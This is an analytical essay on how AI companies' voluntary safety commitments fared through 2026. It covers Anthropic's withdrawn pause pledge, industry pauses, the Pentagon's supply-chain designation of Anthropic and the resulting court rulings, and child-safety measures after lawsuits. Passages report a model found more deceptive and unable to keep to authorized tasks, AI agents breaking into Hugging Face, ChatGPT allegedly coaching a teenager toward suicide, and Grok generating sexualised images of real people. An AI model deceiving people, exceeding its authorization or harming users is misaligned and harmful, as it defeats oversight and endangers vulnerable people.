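One defense of Anthropic is that it always called the policy a living document. This is fairly weak, because the promise was useful to others only if the company would keep it when that became expensive. A better defense is that Anthropic changed the policy openly, and explained why, before it reached the higher levels. It could instead have kept the promise in name by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it would always comply, which would have been more misleading and harder for outsiders to notice.

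The old promise was also less absolute than the dispute suggests. Since October 2024, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. To do so, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic's openness is a good defense against a charge of deception. But it doesn't help people who relied on the promise, and they now have less reason to rely on the next one.

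### What the AI Safety Index found

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached dangerous thresholds. Some cited conditions about competitors. The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost."

The institute collected public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which all four answered. Seven experts then graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. Each expert decided how to weigh the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades but kept the individual ones confidential. Anthropic got a B- for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. Anthropic also had the highest overall grade, a C+, so withdrawing the promise did not put it behind companies that had promised less.

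The finding about pauses is the reviewers' judgment of the documents, and the grades don't measure how much each company weakened its pledge. The institute is also not neutral. In 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause on training the most powerful models. One of the seven experts founded Encode, which sponsored SB 53. But the companies' policies are public, and anyone can confirm the finding about Anthropic by comparing versions 2.2 and 3.0 of its policy. Zhu used a different method, counting changes to frameworks, and also found that most of the changes weakened a commitment.

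Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the finding as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting alternative. Anthropic and OpenAI had just endorsed the option to slow or pause development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. But according to the institute, each company would pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None offered to go first or said what would start or end a pause. This matches the situation in the game where every company makes a conditional promise and all of them continue.

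### Companies that paused anyway

Since the Index came out, however, OpenAI and Anthropic have both stopped or delayed work on their own, starting with OpenAI's partial pause over Astra in August 2026.

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a later model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November instead.

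Anthropic then delayed training its next model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. The company is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to work such as alignment and security. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision.

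These decisions show that a company will sometimes stop even if its competitors do not. The August pause is the best evidence that a written promise can still matter, because the Preparedness Framework calls for a halt at the Critical level. But the pause came soon after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so the company might have paused even without the promise.

All of the delays were short, or are meant to be. In the game, a company that pauses alone loses the race and gets 0, but a delay of a few weeks rarely has that effect. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, since few customers want a model that deceives them. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after it announced its delay. Investors may have liked the decision, but rumours that weekend of a breakthrough by Anthropic in defeating encryption could also have raised the price.

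If a company decides to pause only when the time comes, its competitors also can't plan around the pause or pause in return, because they don't know it will happen.

### Amodei's proposal for common rules

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a way for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Amodei's reasons are that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that the intrusion into Hugging Face convinced him a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He says that pausing made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks, but that an extra year or two would now be very useful.

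His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verifying them.

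Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. This promise is much easier to keep than a promise to pause, because a company gives up little of its lead by letting evaluators in. Their access also provides some of the verification that a conditional pause would need. Amodei says some forms of coordination in the second step are legally difficult and will need government support. He is probably referring to antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree to.

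In the sequel, published at the end of November, Amodei calls for a law that requires risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. He still rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is also a unilateral promise, but it depends entirely on what the company believes.

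Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the first essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when Amodei made his proposal. A rule that slows everyone down could benefit the leading company by making it harder to overtake. The objection is weaker against the second essay, which asks for a law, but Anthropic would still have helped to write the rules that protected its lead.

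One proposed rule would require a company that develops a significantly more powerful model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Nolan reports that Anthropic will try this on its own, but for only 14 days. A company that waited 60 to 90 days alone could lose its lead, while a wait that long for every company would leave them in roughly the same order.

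## When a government rejects a company's own limits

In February 2026, the month it withdrew its promise to pause, Anthropic refused to drop its bans on the US military using its models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The government responded by trying to ban the company from all federal work. The limits were in Anthropic's contract terms but not in any statute, so the dispute shows how much control such terms give a company when a powerful customer rejects them.

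### From accepted terms to a ban

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic wrote looser terms for the Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War) than for ordinary customers. Those terms allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they always contained the two limits.

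The department accepted Anthropic's limits for about two years. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

That changed in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the department to put similar wording in all its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two limits.

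Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of sensitive military systems. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

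Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that relied on it six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March, but the next day Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal.

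### The two principles

Anthropic argued that a supplier may decide what it sells and for what use. Amodei said Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the department makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another vendor.

The government held that a vendor should not limit an elected government's lawful decisions. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, says a company may decline the government's business but can't become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations." He adds that a vendor able to withhold a critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

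The two sides disagreed less about the uses themselves than about who would set the limits. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a Pentagon spokesman saying the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is right, the limits would have ruled out very little that the department wanted to do. But accepting them would have meant accepting Anthropic's reading of "mass surveillance" in any disputed case. Without the limits, Anthropic would have had to rely on the law to stop uses it believed the law did not yet cover.

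The government and Anthropic can respect both principles by no longer doing business with each other, since neither is obliged to. Thayer's point about embedded systems is a good reason for the department to replace Claude, or to insist on different terms before relying on a model. It is a much weaker reason to stop a defense contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the military, as Hegseth's order did.

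### The rulings in California and Washington

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two statutes. Challenges under the newer statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
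|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's and Hegseth's orders, and a designation under an older procurement law | A designation under the 2018 act |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked all three | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the department, by two votes to one |
| Central finding | The government punished Anthropic for its speech | The department had good grounds to see a security risk |

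The March order in California was a preliminary injunction, which preserves the existing situation while a case continues. It did not require the department to keep using Claude. In August, Judge Rita Lin issued a final ruling on three main grounds.

First, she held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticizing it in public. In his memorandum, the only risk assessment behind the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic had engaged "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Second, she held that the government had denied Anthropic due process by imposing the sanctions without first giving it a chance to respond. Michael had feared that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Given that chance, Anthropic could have told him that it has no access to a model once the department has deployed it, which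 the government no longer disputes.

Third, the designation did not meet the requirements of the older law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system. Lin reasoned that openly insisting on contract terms is quite different from sabotage. The department had also failed to explain why milder measures would not work. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.

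The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the department's judgment from the start. In April it declined to suspend the designation, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, because it thought a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company mattered less than keeping judges from managing military procurement during a war. In September the majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the department's systems posed a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the department's action a "spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

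The courts applied different statutes, but they also disagreed about why the government acted. Reason's legal analysis, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), attributes the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not its speech. The distinction matters for any company with its own limits, because the First Amendment protects the company's speech, but that protection largely disappears if the government acted because the company refused contract terms.

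The evidence supports both readings. In the government's favour, Hegseth's threat on 24 February depended only on whether Anthropic accepted the terms, and Michael's memorandum lists the terms as the first thing that raised the risk. But the department had worked under stricter terms for two years without recording any supply-chain concern, and it raised one only after the argument became public. The terms probably explain why the department wanted to end the relationship, and Anthropic's public criticism probably helps explain why the punishment went so far beyond ending it.

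On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases give the prediction some support, but they do not show how often the court rejects such requests.

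Anthropic therefore entered December 2026 with a partial victory. The California court ruled against the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors, though Weinger (2026) reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that the government was expected to appeal. The Washington ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems, including those run by contractors on its behalf.

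### OpenAI's agreement with the department

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the ban. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, the wording Anthropic had rejected, but said it shared Anthropic's objections to mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In the extracts OpenAI released, the limits mostly referred to existing law and department policy. OpenAI said the contract fixed those rules as they stood at signing, so later policy changes would not loosen the limits.

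OpenAI also described technical safeguards. It would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety filters, and involve staff with security clearances. In a leaked memo to his employees, which the California ruling quotes, Amodei called the reported safety layer "safety theater". OpenAI had just taken over his company's customer, so his opinion is weak evidence about how well the safeguards work.

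Critics objected that a ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to the law. In early March OpenAI announced an amendment stating that the department would not intentionally use its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. The full contract remains unpublished, so outsiders cannot check how it defines surveillance, what exceptions it allows, or what OpenAI may do if the department breaks it.

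| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Permitted uses, with two prohibitions | All lawful purposes |
| Source of the limits | The company's own policy | Mostly existing law and department policy, plus the March amendment |
| Means of enforcement | The contract only | The contract, plus the filters and staff OpenAI describes |
| Result | Exclusion from the department's systems | An agreement |

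OpenAI gave up more control than Anthropic over what its limits said, but it may have kept more power to enforce them. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude, so it would probably have learned of a breach only from a leak or from the department itself. A company that runs its own filters in the cloud can block a request when it arrives.

This comparison also weakens the department's stated reason for excluding Anthropic. Michael objected to a vendor that might interfere with a model during an operation. Anthropic had no technical means to do this, while OpenAI, if its description is accurate, has some. The department may have trusted OpenAI more, or cared less about interference than about a vendor openly claiming the right to refuse.

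### What the refusal cost

The 2025 agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full sanctions would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", including the loss of between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and related customers. Even if "multiple billions" means only $2 billion, that is 20 times the yearly value of the agreement. Most of the possible loss would therefore have come from the orders to other agencies and to contractors, rather than from losing the department as a customer.

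Anthropic prepared the estimate itself, for a lawsuit in which a larger loss helped its case, although the government offered no evidence against it. The losses on record are smaller. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had grown and that its federal contracts had not yet been terminated. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had by then been protecting the company for months.

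Anthropic may still lose more business from contractors. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor could legally keep Claude for its civilian work but decide that running two separate systems is too much trouble.

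Anthropic gained a good deal of organized support. The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists 15 briefs from outside groups supporting Anthropic and one supporting the government. The supporters included retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. People who file legal briefs aren't a representative sample of the public, and many were defending free speech or checks on executive power rather than Anthropic's two limits. The brief from competitors' employees is the best sign that the refusal helped Anthropic's standing among people it might want to hire, but it doesn't show that anyone changed jobs.

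The government remained interested in Anthropic's models after the dispute. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. Agencies' demand for the model probably did more to preserve these relationships than Anthropic's early limits did.

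### The June 2026 suspension

In June 2026 the government was concerned that access to Anthropic's technology was too wide, and Anthropic suspended access to new models after the government cited national security. At the time, Anthropic was still suing the Pentagon, which had reaffirmed the supply-chain designation on 3 June, according to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026).

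Anthropic's willingness to suspend access fits its claim that it was not trying to overrule the government on security in general. A company that already promises to restrict dangerous models gives up less of its own policy by restricting a model early than by removing a limit. But the suspension affected when customers get a model, a decision that Anthropic's voluntary policy leaves to the company. A company can challenge a formal government order in court, as Anthropic did with the designation, but if it gives way to an informal request, a judge may have nothing to review.

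### What the early limits protected

Anthropic kept the power to write its limits and to refuse to revise them. The department could not change the contract alone, and after threatening to compel Anthropic to supply it, it excluded the company instead. Anthropic could not keep the department as a customer, and no court said that it should. Lin stated that the department was free to choose another vendor. Even a complete victory in both courts would not restore the two limits to military use of AI, because the department can buy from companies that accept its terms.

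Anthropic had less power to interpret its limits in practice than it had on paper. An Anthropic executive once questioned how the military had used Claude in an operation. Anthropic took no action and later confirmed that it had no objection, but Michael cited the question in his memorandum as evidence of hostility. A company can't do much to interpret its own terms if a customer treats a question about compliance as a threat, especially when the company can't see how the customer uses the product.

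Anthropic also had little control over the consequences of the disagreement. Its contract terms did nothing to prevent the wider sanctions. Free-speech law, procedural rights and the limits of a procurement statute stopped some of them, but a company would have had these same protections however recently it had adopted its limits.

Because Anthropic had set its limits early, it could show two years of security clearances and good reviews under the same terms. Lin used that record as evidence that the department's later fears were a pretext, but it did not persuade the majority in Washington or help in the negotiations. Hegseth's January order applied to every AI contract, regardless of when a vendor had set its limits.

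The wording made more difference. OpenAI stated similar aims, tied them mainly to existing law, and got an agreement. This is only one comparison, and the two companies had different political relationships, so wording may not explain all of the difference. But Congress can change what "all lawful uses" covers. If a statute prohibited using AI for lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, a vendor could accept the department's wording in full and both of Anthropic's limits would still apply.

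## Safeguards adopted after harm to users

Anthropic wrote its military limits before any dispute over them, but Character.AI, OpenAI and xAI took some of their strongest steps to protect the public only after people accused their products of causing serious harm. These three companies still wrote most of their new safeguards themselves, but by then courts, regulators and legislatures were also setting terms.

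### Character.AI and its youngest users

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, many created by other users. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, notes that the company markets the service as "AI that feels alive". Emotional attachment was therefore part of the product's appeal, and some risk to lonely or distressed teenagers was foreseeable from the start.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The company responded at once with modest changes, including a pop-up that directed users to a suicide helpline. In December it announced a separate model for teenagers, but it still allowed teenagers to have open-ended conversations with its characters for another year.

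The pressure grew during that year. More families sued, and the judge in Garcia's case let most of her claims proceed, rejecting the company's argument that free-speech law protected what its chatbots wrote. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they protected children. California's governor signed a chatbot law, SB 243, on 13 October. On 28 October two US senators proposed banning AI companions for minors.

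The next day Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it would limit them to two hours a day, according to *Character.AI to introduce age assurance, block under-18s from general chat* (MLex, 2025). The company almost certainly did not design the restriction overnight in response to the senators' bill. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) and *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) both link the restriction to lawsuits and political pressure, but nobody outside the company can tell which mattered more.

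Character.AI chose to ban minors itself, and its ban went much further than California's new law. Child safety advocates praised the ban, but it works only if the company can identify minors. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports doubts about how the company would check users' ages.

In January 2026 Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News, which reported that the terms were not immediately available. The restriction was already in force, so the settlement did not cause it, though it may have made it harder to reverse.

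### OpenAI after the Raine lawsuit

OpenAI had safeguards against self-harm long before anyone sued it over a suicide. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI says it had trained its models since early 2023 not to provide self-harm instructions and to respond with empathy. It had also begun reminding users to take breaks during long sessions, and when it introduced those reminders, it admitted that its GPT-4o model had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

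On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had isolated him from the people close to him and become his "suicide coach", as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports. OpenAI later replied in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to ThePrint's *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen's death*.

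Both accounts could be true. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might point to a helpline when a user first mentioned suicide and then, many messages later, give an answer that its training was supposed to prevent. The number of times ChatGPT referred a user to help therefore doesn't show that the safeguards worked throughout a conversation.

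OpenAI promised parental controls in the same post and launched them 34 days later. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), parents can link their account to their teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and turn off features such as memory. Linking also reduces the teenager's exposure to violent, sexual and other sensitive content. If the system detects a possible risk of self-harm, trained staff review it and alert the parent if they see signs of acute distress.

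The controls protect only families that use them. The parent and teenager must both agree to link their accounts, and the teenager can later undo the link, although the parent is then told. In January 2026 OpenAI began to address this by estimating which users were under 18 from their stated age, the hours when they were active, and other patterns of use. It automatically applied the content limits to anyone it thought was a minor. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says that adults whom the system misjudges can prove their age with a selfie.

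Seven months later the company put all users it identified as teenagers into a separate version of ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings. These rules address a different danger from the ban on self-harm instructions, because a chatbot that refuses every dangerous request can still become a teenager's only confidant.

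OpenAI wrote all these terms, with input on the parental controls from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general were then reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure, so the company had a strong reason to listen to them.

The litigation continued after the changes. A California court coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI in February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In June, Florida became the first state to sue the company, and British Columbia sued in September.

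On 14 October eight more states filed separate but largely identical suits. All but one of them had Republican attorneys general (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, identify two main charges: that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. In their complaints, the states call some of OpenAI's safety measures a façade and say that users can easily get around some of the guardrails.

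OpenAI replied that its protections for minors were among the best in the industry. It also said that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). That average is not very reassuring, because the greatest danger is to the few who talk to ChatGPT for hours, and OpenAI says its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations.

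One newer lawsuit concerns a death that came after the first round of changes. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, about three months after OpenAI began predicting users' ages. His family alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he expressed suicidal thoughts. If so, the safeguards failed him, perhaps because ChatGPT did not identify him as a minor, or perhaps because it did and still responded badly. His father said the family had never worried about the technology, and parents who aren't worried are unlikely to set up parental controls.

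### Grok and images of real people

xAI had the clearest warning. Its chatbot, Grok, works inside X, the social network that xAI owns. In August 2025 the company launched an image and video tool with a "spicy" mode, and journalists soon used it to produce topless videos of Taylor Swift. Apps that digitally undress people were already notorious.

In late December, X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis, underwear or sexual poses. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days (about 190 a minute), including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted pictures of people in swimwear as sexualised, so the images varied widely in severity.

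India's government demanded action on 2 January 2026. A week later X restricted Grok's image generation on its network to paying subscribers, though people could still use the separate Grok app for free. The British government said the change insulted victims by turning the ability to make unlawful images into a paid service. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days, and on 12 January Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation.

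On 14 January X said that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. California's attorney general announced an investigation the same day, and the European Commission opened one later that month. Malaysia and Indonesia restored access to Grok after X told them what it had changed. In early February, however, Reuters reporters found that Grok would still make sexualised images of people even when told that the subjects did not consent.

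xAI wrote its own restrictions, but regulators judged whether they were good enough. The two countries that blocked Grok could make its return depend on their answer, and Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. These powers existed before the scandal, so xAI had never had complete control over the consequences of generating such images.

### App stores and business partners

An app store can act faster than a regulator because it controls distribution by contract. On 9 January 2026 three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores until X dealt with the images. Both stores have rules against sexually exploitative apps, and Google's specifically ban apps that claim to undress people.

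Removing the apps would have cut xAI off from most new phone users within hours, without a hearing or trial, but neither company did so that month. Removing a major social network would have angered many users and invited accusations of censorship, so the stores had reasons to hesitate that a regulator would not have had. They may have pressured xAI privately, but their public response suggests that large apps are less likely than small ones to be removed for breaking store rules.

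App stores can also affect companies indirectly, through age ratings. The eight states cite the 12+ and 13+ ratings OpenAI claimed for its app as part of the façade of safety. A developer that chooses a low rating to reach more users may later have to defend that rating in court.

Business partners may also become defendants. Nolan (2026) notes in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that Google was a defendant in Garcia's case and had rehired Character.AI's two founders. A company that can be sued over a smaller partner's product has good reason to insist on safeguards before investing. There is no public evidence that Google did so.

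### How quickly each company acted

| | Character.AI | OpenAI | xAI's Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk known by | October 2024 at the latest | Early 2023 for self-harm; August 2025 at the latest for emotional dependency | August 2025 at the latest |
| Start of the main pressure | Garcia lawsuit, October 2024 | Raine lawsuit, 26 August 2025 | India's demand, 2 January 2026 |
| First changes | Helpline pop-up, October 2024 | Parental controls, 29 September 2025 | Limit to paying users on X, 9 January 2026 |
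| Stronger changes | End of open-ended chat for minors, 25 November 2025 | Age prediction, 20 January 2026; teen version, 18 August 2026 | Limits on editing images of real people, 14 January 2026 |
| Time from the main pressure to the first stronger change | 13 months | 5 months | 12 days |
| Who wrote the changes | The company | The company, after consulting advocates and officials | The company, under pressure from regulators |
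| Legal response | SB 243 in October 2025; settlements in January 2026 | SB 243; lawsuits by nine states and British Columbia | Blocks in two countries; investigations in Britain, California and the EU |

The intervals don't measure how much each company cared about safety. xAI mostly had to restrict a feature, while OpenAI had to build a system to estimate users' ages. xAI also faced immediate blocks in whole countries, whereas OpenAI faced litigation, which can take years to reach a verdict.

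### What chatbot laws added

California's legislature passed SB 243 after Garcia campaigned for it, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", systems that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes customer service bots and some others. A general assistant such as ChatGPT can probably meet the definition when people use it for companionship, though its maker could dispute this.

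| | SB 243 | Voluntary changes |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | The operator must have a protocol to prevent harmful content and refer users to crisis services, and must publish details of it | OpenAI trained its models to do this from early 2023; Character.AI added a helpline pop-up in 2024 |
| Breaks for minors | A reminder at least every three hours by default | OpenAI reminds users during long sessions, at intervals it chooses |
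| Sexual content for minors | Reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against telling minors to engage in sexual conduct | OpenAI also restricts romantic roleplay; Character.AI ended open-ended chat |
| Identifying minors | No general duty to check ages | OpenAI predicts age; Character.AI introduced age checks |
| Parents | No parental controls required | OpenAI offers linked accounts and alerts |
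| Reporting | Annual reports to the state from July 2027 | OpenAI publishes some results of its own tests |
| Consequences of a breach | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The company decides, unless another law applies |

On most of these topics, the companies' own changes were stricter than SB 243, which neither keeps minors away from companion chatbots nor alerts their parents. The law adds a minimum that a company can't quietly remove, regular reports to the state, and a right for injured users to sue. If a company failed to send the reminders and 100,000 users could each prove an injury and one violation, the company would owe them at least $100 million. Few users could probably prove that a missed reminder injured them, but the possible total is far above the $1 million maximum for a violation of SB 53.

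The law's extra duties toward minors apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to check. A company that predicts users' ages may acquire knowledge that triggers those duties, while a competitor that doesn't could argue that it never knew. Voluntary age prediction is therefore more valuable than the law's text suggests, but it may also increase the legal burden on the company that adopts it.

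A similar New York law took effect in November 2025. Operators of AI companions must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind all users, not just minors, at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day for violations.

On the day he signed SB 243, California's governor vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He objected that it might amount to a total ban on minors' use of these products. Sixteen days later, Character.AI announced its own ban on open-ended chat for minors, which suggests that pressure from lawsuits can lead a company to accept a stricter rule than a governor is willing to impose.

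### Whether waiting cost the companies control

Character.AI's restriction came too late to prevent California's law. If the company had adopted it in 2023, Garcia might have had no case, and legislators would have had one less reason to act. But SB 243 applies to every operator of a companion chatbot, including any that had protected minors from the start. Companies that waited therefore also took some control away from their more careful competitors, much as the Bhopal disaster hurt the whole chemical industry.

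The companies kept much of the power to write their own safeguards. SB 243 lets operators decide the details of their suicide protocols, and it would not stop Character.AI from bringing back open-ended chat for teenagers, though the settlements might. The companies lost more control over what happens after a failure, which courts and regulators now help decide. Part of that loss had little to do with when the companies adopted safeguards, because consumer protection and injury law already applied to them.

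In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to young users, and to stronger safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. Levy reports that Meta then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. A company that has to accept costly terms has an interest in its rivals accepting them too. When the eight states sued, OpenAI likewise said that it wanted policies for the whole industry and "not just one company".

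OpenAI's record is the best evidence that early safeguards would not have prevented every lawsuit, because the company had trained its models to respond to suicidal users more than two years before the Raines sued. For a service with a billion users, a safeguard that fails one person in a million still fails 1,000 people. Coordinated cases later rose from 12 to 33, but many of the new suits may concern earlier harm, and publicity about the first cases probably encouraged other families to sue, so the increase doesn't show that the later safeguards were useless. How courts treat a company whose precautions failed to prevent harm is a separate question of negligence and product liability.

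Companies may also have needed to see the harm before they knew which safeguards mattered. OpenAI says it learned over time that its safety training could degrade in long conversations, a problem less obvious than the need to refuse a request for self-harm instructions. After working with more than 170 mental health experts, the company reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that it had cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. OpenAI set those standards itself, but a reduction that large suggests that experience helped.

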